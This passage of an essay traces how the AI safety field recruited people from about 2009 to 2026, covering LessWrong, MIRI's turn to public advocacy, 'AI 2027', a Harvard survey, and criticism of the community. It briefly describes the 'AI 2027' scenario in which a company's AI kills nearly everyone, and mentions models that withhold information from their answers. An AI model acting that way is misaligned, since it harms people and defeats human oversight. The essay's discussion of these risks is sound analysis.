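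Lightcone divided each organization's total mentions by its spending in the years the survey covered. It got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for itself and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, but called the exercise "an abuse of numbers". Lightcone was asking for $3 million at the time. A slightly different estimate of either budget could erase the gap between the two figures.

It left Yudkowsky's writing out of the comparison because the cost of that writing was unclear. If the institute had paid him his 2011 salary of $80,000 a year from his first posts on Overcoming Bias in 2006 to the last chapter of HPMOR in 2015, the cost would have been roughly $670,000. His 45 mentions would then come to 67 per million dollars, ten times Lightcone's figure, and that count leaves out everyone he had influenced before 2020. Writing can be very cheap for its effect because new readers cost nothing. But a funder who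 saw this number in 2023 could not have bought more of the same, because the money would have gone to another writer, and most serial novels do not find hundreds of thousands of readers.

### Readings tested on machine learning researchers

Everyone in these surveys already had some interest in the field. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns instead showed introductions to AI safety to people who had not gone looking for them. They recruited 28 researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences and asked them to rate a selection of eight articles and talks by how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

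The machine learning researchers preferred technical arguments to philosophical ones, and material written by and for people in their field. Their favorite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who had told MIRI in 2013 that mathematicians might not have the best skills for its work. Steinhardt argued that machine learning systems can change in kind as they grow, so researchers should expect some surprises. The least popular was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who went premise by premise through the case that AI systems might seek power and cause a catastrophe.

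Neither the Sequences nor HPMOR was among the eight, so the test can't show how these researchers would have reacted to Yudkowsky. But it suggests that an introduction that works well for a philosophical teenager may be wrong for a professional. The Puerto Rico meeting had relied on the same idea, with Russell and Horvitz inviting their own colleagues.

With 28 people, the order of the readings in the middle of the ranking could easily be chance. A larger problem is that approving of a reading is very different from changing careers. Researchers may like an article because it requires little of them, and may still be thinking a year later about the one that annoyed them most. Gates and Burns measured immediate reactions, as Samin did when he asked olympiad winners to rate HPMOR, but they at least included people with no reason to rate the readings kindly.

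### How credit shrinks

None of the four measures from 2020 adjusts for people who would have entered the field anyway, though such people existed. Thirteen of the 217 respondents said they had found two parts of the same community separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and learned only later that they were connected. Most of them would presumably have arrived through one part if the other had not existed. Rose hadn't asked about separate discoveries like these and thought the true number was probably much higher.

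A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that N researchers credit a channel, and that a share *a* of them would have joined without it. Each of the others does Y years of work that would not have happened. Those who would have joined anyway do so *d* years sooner because of the channel. The channel's real contribution, in years of research, is

N × [(1 − *a*) × Y + *a* × *d*].

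In an example with invented numbers, 40 researchers all name the same book, Y is 10 years and *d* is 1 year.

| Share who would have joined anyway | Years of research added |
|---|---|
| 0% | 400 |
| 50% | 220 |
| 80% | 112 |
| 95% | 58 |

A survey would find the same 40 grateful readers in every row. In the 95% row, most of the book's contribution is the year it saved people who would have joined anyway.

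By comparison, if only 15 researchers credit a workshop and 20% of them would have joined without it, the workshop added 15 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 123 years of research. The book would rank far higher by mentions, but it would have added more research only if fewer than about 77% of its readers would have joined anyway.

The share of readers who would have joined the field anyway has probably risen over time. In 2009, a student could learn about AI risk from the Sequences, a few of Bostrom's papers and not much else, so someone who missed Yudkowsky's essays might well have missed the subject. By 2018, students could also hear about it from a career adviser, a bestselling book, a TED talk or a university club. Forty readers from 2009 would therefore account for much more research that would not otherwise have happened than 40 from 2018, and most of Open Philanthropy's respondents came from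 the later period.

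## From recruiting researchers to warning the public, 2022 to 2026

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that MIRI had failed to solve alignment, that nobody else had a plan likely to work, and that humanity would probably not survive. Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he meant it. A commenter explained, with approval from Yudkowsky and Soares, that only the title and the last answer in the post were jokes.

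Yudkowsky seems to have written the post for people already working on the problem, but it may also have brought in newcomers. In its 2024 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure quoted John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who "would not be surprised" if most of the people who got into alignment over the following year had done so mainly because of the post.

### How an admission of failure could recruit

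Wentworth based his impression on what newcomers told him. Most said they had not realized how bad things looked, or something like "I thought the MIRI folks were on it". People like this may already accept the argument about AI, but they see no reason to learn the mathematics because they think more capable people are doing the work. News that the experts are stuck removes that excuse. It also weakens the worry that had kept some people from contacting Salamon in 2009, that the institute wanted only geniuses, because someone less brilliant with a different idea has less to be embarrassed about if the geniuses have failed.

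Yudkowsky also gave his readers a way to think about work that would probably fail. He proposed measuring "dignity" by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1%. A project that raises it to 0.2% adds about one bit, although humanity is still almost certainly doomed. Doubling the odds ten times, starting from 0.1%, would bring *p* to about 51%.

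Measuring progress in bits changes how a small improvement feels to the person making it, but not which project is best, because everyone starts from the same *p* and more bits always mean a better chance of survival. Someone choosing between work on alignment and work on malaria, for example, would still have to ask what a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of survival is worth.

Other readers found the post discouraging. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to maximize the log odds. But it calls Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing" and prefers a phrase from card games, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win. Another reader said the post had made them cry and suggested the community needed help with its mental health.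 Wentworth would not have met anyone who read the post and decided to stay away.

His impression came from occasional conversations, and he said only that a majority would not surprise him. A researcher who publishes on LessWrong is also more likely to meet newcomers who read it. In the same twelve months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave many people a reason to worry about AI that did not depend on Yudkowsky.

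In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, only about one respondent in eight put any of Yudkowsky's writing in their top four influences, which is rough evidence against the idea that one post had drawn most newcomers. But the survey covered several years and, because it was by invitation, probably missed many people who had only just started. The post probably recruited some newcomers, but there is little reason to believe it recruited most of them.

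### MIRI puts the public before research

MIRI had begun to scale back its own alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood how to make it safe.

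Bourgon's main reason was that MIRI no longer expected any alignment research, including its own, to succeed in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

He also thought the public had reacted better than expected. In a March 2023 article in *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. MIRI reported that the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

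Yudkowsky and Soares went further than their organization. They thought that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment at all. That left them little reason to look for alignment researchers, which both had spent years doing.

The decision reversed MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013. But MIRI reasoned in a similar way both times, by asking what others were already doing. In 2013 it left publicity to Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige. By 2024 many organizations were lobbying politely for modest rules, and MIRI claimed that many of their staff agreed with it in private but watered down the message in public. So it chose to be blunt. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wrote in the strategy that MIRI published in May 2024, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." (The Overton window is the range of ideas a politician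 can support without seeming extreme.)

The two strategies also needed different people. A mathematician could help MIRI in 2013 without sharing its fears, while a senator who wanted to help in 2024 needed no mathematics but had to believe that AI might kill everyone. Voters and officials who accept the argument can act on it without years of study or a job in the field. But a worldwide halt needs the support of governments that distrust each other, whereas a research team may need only a few dozen people.

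MIRI still wanted to reach technical people. Duleba called them its biggest advocates and thought them least likely to be won over by a charismatic campaign for the other side. She also wanted them to test MIRI's arguments. But the employees she most needed were writers, and she had found it easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach someone who already agreed with MIRI to write well. Muehlhauser had reasoned the same way about mathematicians in 2012.

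Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. In a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, she argued that research was what MIRI did best, at least in the longer run. She thought that government science advisers, regulators and the people who ran AI companies needed better technical evidence of the danger more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She also expected influencing the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. A reader who welcomed the change said that MIRI had presumably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and that a public campaign might require quite different skills.

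For a while, little of the change was visible from outside. Roko, a LessWrong user, asked what MIRI had been doing over the past year, given that it had about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. A member of MIRI's communications team answered that making the change had taken up much of 2024. According to MIRI, that team had two people at the start of 2024. By the end of 2025 it had about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and it had a book to promote.

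### "AI 2027"

In April 2025, some months before MIRI's book came out, a small forecasting organization called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a story that reached a large audience. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and had written about AI on LessWrong for years. The story follows an invented American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Yudkowsky had argued for much the same feedback loop in his 2008 debate with Hanson, and "AI 2027" added dates to it. The story has two endings. In one, the company races a Chinese rival and its AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

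The authors also published the estimates behind the plot, which gave critics particular numbers to attack. Oliver Habryka, who had recommended the 2019 grant for copies of HPMOR and who runs Lightcone, thinks the story's timeline is too short. (Lightcone built the website, so he had no obvious motive to find fault with it.)

While raising money at the end of 2025, Lightcone reported more than 9 million views and guessed that about 100 million people had read or watched something about the forecast. The guess is much less reliable than the count because it adds up videos, articles and social media posts whose audiences overlap.

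"AI 2027" had about 5 million visitors in 2025, more than LessWrong's 4.2 million. But LessWrong's visitors opened about five pages each, compared with two for "AI 2027". LessWrong may therefore have been better at keeping visitors, although a visitor could read the whole forecast on a single page.

Kokotajlo explained the forecast to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview published in May 2025 (Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). The forecast's best-known reader in government was the US vice president, JD Vance, who said he had read it. When asked about a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China might not pause too.

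One LessWrong reader concluded that the forecast had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. Another thought it an immense success that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable. Both can be right, because the forecast got the vice president's attention without changing American policy. Neither result shows whether the forecast recruited anyone, and nobody appears to have asked its millions of readers whether any of them changed careers.

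### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Much of their case rests on the idea that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, without knowing what each number does. So even if they could describe exactly what goal the system should have, they could not check that training had produced it.

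This shifts the emphasis from the Sequences, in which Yudkowsky spent more time on how hard human values are to describe. A modern chatbot can describe human values quite well, so the older argument would sound dated to a new reader. The book's argument is also easier for a politician to use, because the recommended response, stopping the companies, doesn't require solving a philosophical problem first.

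In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander pointed out that MIRI and its more cautious allies each thought their own approach was also better publicity. The cautious side wanted to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thought the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a plain one.

In an appeal for $6 million, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that millions of people had watched interviews with its authors. MIRI also said that several members of Congress had described the book as a valuable influence on their thinking. Anyone can check the bestseller list, but MIRI did not name the members of Congress or say how their thinking had changed, and their praise may have been politeness. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, and planned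 to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. In a discussion of the appeal on the EA Forum, someone replying for MIRI conceded that, apart from the book and its publicity, its past work gave outsiders little help in judging its new plans.

The appeal's results are some evidence that the message moved people to act. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that about 350 donors, 195 of them new, gave a total of $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking program, added $1.6 million. But MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and many of the new donors could have first heard of the organization at any time in those six years. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, together about seven times as much as the roughly 350 other donors.

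Most of this money will not pay for alignment research. For 2026, MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, largely on how governments could enforce a halt. It was still recruiting researchers and planned to mentor newcomers to that work, but it now wanted people who understood treaties and computer chips. In 2026, MIRI also gave away 1,000 e-books of *If Anyone Builds It*, whereas in 2013 it had given away HPMOR.

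### A survey at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to measure how the book's argument affects an audience. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in an anonymous survey before and after the event.

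The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but most people didn't change their answer, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
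|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The argument had the most effect on people who knew least about it. This could be because it gave them new information, or because newcomers are easier to impress. The experts might have heard everything before, or found Kestin's objections stronger than the answers. Only two experts changed their estimates, so their result could easily be due to chance.

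After listening to an author for an hour, people may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even on an anonymous form. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. Soares was judging the effect of his own talk, but he and Kestin were open about most of these problems. The audience was also unusual, because those who chose to attend already put the risk at about 50% on average. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question without the assumption that companies would be left alone.

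In AI Impacts' informal poll of the American public, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, adding counterarguments to the case for AI risk reversed the direction of its effect. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments but still became more worried, possibly because Soares was there to answer them, whereas nobody answered the objections that people read in the poll.

The Harvard survey also shows how far MIRI's aims had moved. At most 13 of the 89 people were students or postdoctoral researchers, and 13 others had retired. Its questions make sense if the aim was to change public opinion, since they covered whether AI risk should be a global priority (96% agreed afterward, up from 93%) but not whether anyone was considering working on it.

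### How people enter the field now

Someone who finishes the book and wants to do technical research has far more options than a reader of the Sequences had in 2009. A common path starts with an online course on the main arguments and methods, such as those run by BlueDot Impact. The student then learns machine learning and applies for a fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, pays participants a stipend and pairs them with experienced researchers for several weeks. Anthropic also runs a paid fellowship. Fellows then look for jobs on the safety teams of AI companies, at nonprofits or in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

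None of these steps requires having read Yudkowsky. The old five steps remain, but different organizations now specialize in them, and a person can go through most of them in public, with deadlines and application forms.

LessWrong still helps bring people into AI safety research, partly because it has made the research easier to learn. Lightcone Infrastructure estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public writing, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 many people could get started with 20 to 30 hours of reading the best posts. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was less positive about the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, saying it had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10."

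Some of these posts recruited people directly. In 2018 Alex Zhu, another researcher, wrote a long FAQ explaining Paul Christiano's plan for alignment research, which many readers had found hard to follow. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, called Zhu's explanation a major reason he ended up working on Christiano's plan. He was already interested in the subject, and the post showed him where to start, which is what MIRI's list of open problems was supposed to do for capable people in 2012.

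LessWrong's traffic also followed the news about AI. Many measures of its activity peaked in 2023, which Lightcone attributed to ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. Those measures fell in 2024, but in 2025 the site had almost twice as many visitors as the year before. Its staff say AI chatbots now seem to send it hundreds or thousands of people a day. A student who asks a chatbot about the danger from AI may therefore end up reading the Sequences, and would probably say in a survey that they found LessWrong through a chatbot or a search.

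It is hard to tell how much LessWrong and HPMOR contribute to the current supply of researchers. Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey is old for a field that changes this quickly, and Samin's 2026 survey of olympiad winners measured how much they liked the novel. CFAR's 2019 count of alignment researchers is no longer a useful guide to the field's size, because companies and governments have built safety teams since then.

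Many people now want to enter the neighboring field of AI policy. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, chose 29 fellows in 2025 from more than 5,600 applicants, or about 190 for each place. MIRI's 2018 summer program had about six applicants for each place. In 2025, alumni of programs at GovAI, an AI governance research center, went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

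Many of the 5,600 must have applied to several programs at once, and some were surely unqualified. Technical programs may also have a different ratio. But if even one applicant in twenty was good enough, IAPS turned away about 250 capable people in a single year. In that case, another popular book would mostly increase the number of people turned away. A funder who wanted more people working on AI policy would do better to pay for more places and mentors.

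## The charges that recruitment sped up AI and narrowed the field

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Yudkowsky had by then spent about 20 years warning people not to build AGI before they knew how to make it safe.

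Critics make the same point as an accusation. They also argue that the essays, the novel and the conferences drew in a narrow group of people, and that some of them came to harm in the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky himself complains that people he had to persuade were never likely to do the research he needed.

### Whether the warnings started the race

Retellings have slightly exaggerated Altman's remark. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, introduces Yudkowsky as someone Altman "thinks deserves a Nobel Prize", though Altman said only that this was possible. The Spectator repeats the phrase about OpenAI without mentioning that Altman had a motive for using it. He was arguing that the world would be safest if AGI came soon and then improved slowly, and his case was helped by the claim that the best-known pessimist had been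 speeding up AI all along.

Still, the remark fits what Altman wrote at the time. In two blog posts in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. He told Musk in a May email, which later came out in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI in December.

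The email shows how a warning about AGI can become a reason to build it. A reader who learns that AGI is possible and that a careless builder could kill everyone may decide that nobody should build it. But if he expects somebody to build it anyway, and trusts himself more than Google, he has a reason to start a company. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's founding was a disaster, but the Singularity Institute had once planned to build the first AGI itself for a similar reason.

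The evidence about the other companies is more mixed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in late 2024 that ideas from the site had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI), but apparently not Meta. He pointed out that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had attended a CFAR workshop in 2015, that Musk had evidently read a good deal of LessWrong, and that many of Anthropic's leaders read the site or wrote for it. He also said that DeepMind's Shane Legg had directly credited Yudkowsky with his decision to work on AGI. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, though, Legg traced his expectation of AGI by about 2028 to a book by Kurzweil he had read around 2001. Both could have influenced him, but Kurzweil's book would have been available without Yudkowsky.

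A founder can read a website and be heavily influenced by it without having founded the company because of it. Habryka also made the claim in a fundraising appeal that presented influence over powerful people as one reason to donate. But he wrote in the same appeal that the wider community's negative effects were probably about as large as its positive ones, "with unclear overall sign", and he had little reason to tell donors that unless he believed it.

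In one case, the link between the essays and the money is more direct, because the essays helped recruit someone who then funded a new competitor in AI. Jaan Tallinn, who credited Yudkowsky's writing with drawing him to the subject, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they wanted to take safety more seriously, and they would probably have found other investors without him.

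Guesses about how much all this sped up AI vary widely. Pace and Habryka raised the question in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which explained why they were closing a Berkeley office for people working on AI risk. They thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably had a large effect on when powerful AI would arrive. In the discussion that followed, one person guessed that the community had sped up AI by about five years, and was very angry about it. Another gave roughly a 3% chance that the speed-up was more than ten years, because computing hardware kept getting cheaper and somebody would have tried the same methods within a decade. Both had thought about the question a good deal, but neither offered a model to support their guess.

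Some history supports the argument from hardware. In 2012, a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for computer games won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By then Google had started a project on large neural networks, and Facebook soon opened a laboratory under Yann LeCun, who has never accepted the argument about AI risk. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind GPT, in 2017. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, points out that training a language model then took only a handful of graphics processors, so a university could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. This is evidence that the technology didn't depend on anyone who had read Yudkowsky. It doesn't settle when the technology would have arrived without them, because it was OpenAI that made the breakthrough,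 in 2018, rather than a university.

A speed-up also has to be set against the research that recruitment made possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would have been 30 years away, and that recruiting brought it five years closer while making the safety field *k* times as large. The total research done before AGI would be at least as great as before if

*k* × (30 − 5) ≥ 30,

which requires only *k* ≥ 1.2. The early efforts must have enlarged a field of a few people by more than 20%, so on this measure they come out well ahead. But research isn't the only use for time. A legislature needs years to pass a law and governments need longer to negotiate a treaty, and neither goes faster because more mathematicians are working on alignment. For anyone who now puts their hopes in an international halt, as MIRI does, five lost years are much more expensive than the formula suggests.

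The companies also employ safety researchers. Rohin Shah listed some of what DeepMind's alignment teams had worked on since he joined in late 2020, including ways to find information that a model holds but leaves out of its answers, ways to supervise systems on tasks people can't easily check, and attempts to work out what happens inside a network. Habryka suspected that much of this was meant to make alignment look respectable to colleagues. Shah replied that some of it was, especially his own part, and that he thought this was worth doing, but that it was wrong to describe all of DeepMind's work that way. The institute was trying to do something close to this when its staff talked to Moshe Looks at Google, since it too wanted to persuade the people who build a system to worry about it.

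Newer programs at least have figures on where their recruits go. MATS, a research fellowship, found that 78% of the alumni it surveyed were working on alignment, in a job or independently, and 1.4% were doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Someone inside the program later gave a less favorable ratio of about eight safety jobs to one in capabilities. Even that would be a good result if all the jobs mattered equally, but one founder can matter more than a thousand employees. A program could therefore send nearly everyone into safety and still do harm through one alumnus who starts a company.

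Defenders also argue, fairly, that if the community is blamed for every company that borrowed its ideas, it should be credited for the fact that anyone was prepared when AI became powerful. On this view, a world without the community would have had a few more years before powerful AI arrived but would have known less about the danger. The founders' own words leave little doubt that the community influenced some of them. But nobody has shown by how many years, if at all, it moved the arrival of AGI, and the case that it made things worse depends on that number.

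### Who came and who stayed away

The people who arrived through LessWrong had a lot in common, and few were women. The shortage of women partly reflects the pool of candidates, since women earn only about a fifth of American computer science degrees. The more serious complaint is that people with similar backgrounds and reading will miss the same things.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, follows three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) that brought several communities together. It describes four channels through which these ideas spread and developed: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. "Epistemic culture" is a sociologist's term for the habits and institutions that a group uses to decide what counts as knowledge.

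These channels can attract newcomers and also teach them the field's assumptions through work that feels independent. Someone who answers a forecasting question about when AGI will arrive has, for the moment, accepted that AGI is a definite thing that will arrive. The sponsor of a prize chooses both the question and the judges. Readers of the Sequences similarly learned about scope insensitivity before learning why it was being taught.

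According to a description of Ahmed's work by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members of this community have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, which keeps their views in the global debate. Matt Clifford, who helped organize Britain's 2023 AI summit, noticed similar views in China, where the Beijing Academy of AI showed him a list of risks very like one he would expect to find on LessWrong. He didn't know how much LessWrong had to do with it. The resemblance would count in the list's favor only if Chinese researchers had reached it on their own rather than copied it.

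Ahmed and her colleagues describe how ideas moved among people who stayed. Their account can't show how many others the culture put off, which would require interviews with people who took an interest and then left. The higher rate of dislike for rationalist sources in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is a hint, but those respondents had also stayed.

The definition of the field can exclude people as well. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the idea that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this definition, a researcher who studies biased hiring software or invasions of privacy already works on AI safety. But they observe that people in the field often talk as if it were about catastrophes from future systems, which they think is a mistake, and such a researcher may never have had reason to think the field's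 jobs and grants were meant for her. The Singularity Institute had good reason to specialize in 2003, because a small charity has to choose and work on extinction was far scarcer than work on privacy. Those are weaker reasons for a much larger field to keep the same boundary.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements overlap in their members and ideas, inherited much from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and gave rise to the wish to build AGI. In their view, the people who promise paradise through AGI and the people who warn that it may kill everyone belong to one movement, and both draw attention and money away from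 people AI already harms.

The groups did overlap. The Summits put people who were enthusiastic about AI on the same stage as people who were worried about it, and Thiel funded both groups. But a shared history doesn't mean that people want the same thing now. Yudkowsky began as a singularitarian who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and ended up asking governments to forbid it, so a label that covers both positions isn't very informative about either. The origin of an idea is also poor evidence about whether it is true.

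The paper also makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against what it is supposed to do. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems for particular purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a different starting point that companies can't check what goals their training has produced. The two camps rarely cooperate, though both would like the companies to stop trying to build AGI. This lack of cooperation may be the clearest harm done by the narrow culture, if some of the critics could have been allies.

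Some people inside the field agree with much of this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field, in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, what big mistakes the community had made. Their answers included relying too much on theory, being too insular, putting people off with extreme views and supporting the leading AI companies. According to Transformer's article, people worried about AI built their own forums, institutes and funders and so escaped academia's slow publishing and timid incentives, which Yudkowsky had complained about in 2008, but they may also have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is peer review by people who did not join the field because of the author's fiction.

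Geography has made this worse. In the discussion about the Berkeley office, someone who knew the scene well described a strong but unclear status hierarchy in the Bay Area and constant pressure to adopt the right views. Several researchers had said they thought better after moving away. The pressure had apparently grown after Bankman-Fried's FTX collapsed in 2022, when there was less money and people worried more about seeming sensible to the remaining funders.

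One recent critic on LessWrong, who accepts the case for AI risk, thinks that AI safety has surrounded itself with people who don't point out what it has overlooked. He describes them as mostly young, left-leaning and living near Berkeley, and compares them to Voldemort's followers in HPMOR, who stay silent when Voldemort asks whether he has overlooked anything. He points to a long public discussion about where the community's organizations might move, in which people worried about ticks and mosquitoes but hardly anyone asked whom they would stop meeting. He also thinks that Yudkowsky wasted an appearance on EconTalk, an economics podcast with many free-market listeners. Such listeners object to any authority that nobody can remove, and Yudkowsky could have described a superintelligence as such an authority, but he gave roughly the talk he gives everywhere.

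The best reply is that the field has changed since the period the critics mostly describe. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong study of the field's funding and publications, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Investors also put about $268 million into safety startups. Half a dozen national bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and agencies in Canada and Australia, turned what had been "a one-donor field" into an international one, and an engineer can now join a government institute without ever having been to Berkeley.

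The new government institutes address the complaint about money better than the complaint about ideas. New institutes need experienced people, and in 2023 most of those people had entered the field through the old community. If a government hires them and uses their list of risks, it adds a funder but not yet a different way of thinking. That might come later, as the institutes train their own people.

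### Harm in a close community

The visiting fellows program had worked partly because people lived and argued together for weeks. That closeness also gave a few people a lot of power over others, and some of the results were very bad.

Bloomberg Businessweek's 2023 article on the subject also includes Sonia Joseph's account of reading HPMOR at 14. She said that after she moved to the Bay Area, an older AI researcher followed her home from a gathering and insisted on staying the night, and that she felt unsafe until he left. Other women described sexual harassment or worse. They often had trouble complaining because the man involved might also be part of their social life, housing and job prospects. These are allegations, which the magazine checked as well as it could, and no court has ruled on most of them. But several women independently described the same obstacle to reporting, which is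 good evidence that it was real.

The article also covers Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who has written about her psychotic breakdown in 2017. She had come to believe that she was evil and had destroyed much of the world with demonic powers. She had taken psychedelic drugs, but she also blamed her work, where she and her colleagues talked about catastrophe and thought that what they did might decide the future. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, argued in reply that a smaller circle outside MIRI deserved more of the blame. The cause of her breakdown is still disputed, and one person's history can't separate the effects of a job, drugs, friends and a predisposition to psychosis.

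The worst events involve the Zizians, a small group around the blogger known as Ziz. Ziz had read LessWrong, moved to California hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe, and attended CFAR events, then turned against CFAR and MIRI. In November 2019, Ziz and three others in masks blocked the entrance to a site where CFAR alumni were holding a retreat, and the police arrested them. News reports have since linked members of the group to six deaths. In 2022, a landlord in Vallejo, California, survived a sword attack and shot one of the attackers dead, and the parents of one associate were killed in Pennsylvania that December. In January 2025, someone stabbed the landlord to death shortly before he could testify. Three days later, a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont.

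It is much harder to say how much of this the community caused. Ziz used words and ideas from LessWrong, including an extreme version of the argument that one should never give in to threats. But the group had also broken with nearly everyone else there, and CFAR was one of its targets. The number of deaths doesn't show that the essays made readers violent. If HPMOR had 200,000 readers, a random group of Americans that size would account for about 100 killings in ten years, at a murder rate of about five per 100,000 a year. But this comparison is too generous to the community, because these deaths, unlike random killings, are connected with one small group that shared a philosophy. It makes more sense to ask why the community produced this group, and others that were less violent but also damaged their members.

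Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the community, asked that question in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay for the magazine Asterisk based on interviews with people who had been in or near such groups. Part of Brennan's answer is that the Sequences seem to promise readers an art of thinking that will make them effective and happy, and put them among the few people who shape the future. Most readers find that this doesn't happen and get on with their lives, but some look for a teacher who claims to know what is missing.

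Brennan thinks the way a group lives matters as well. The groups that went wrong tended to cut members off from outside friends and jobs, and to spend a great deal of time analyzing one another's minds. Their members also believed that the fate of the world depended on them, which can make almost any sacrifice look reasonable. The explanation is convincing partly because most of these features also appear in destructive churches and therapy groups that have nothing to do with AI. It suggests that belief in a coming catastrophe adds to the danger but isn't enough to cause it, since thousands of people hold that belief while living with their families and working ordinary jobs.

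Brennan started from groups that had failed, so the essay can't show how many idealistic group houses had the same features and turned out fine. The Santa Clara house may have been one of them, and it probably helped that its fellows could leave after a few weeks. The essay does suggest an easy precaution, which is that a recruiter shouldn't also be the recruit's landlord, therapist and employer. Newer programs that pay a stipend for a few months and then send people to look for a job elsewhere come closer to that than the early ones did.

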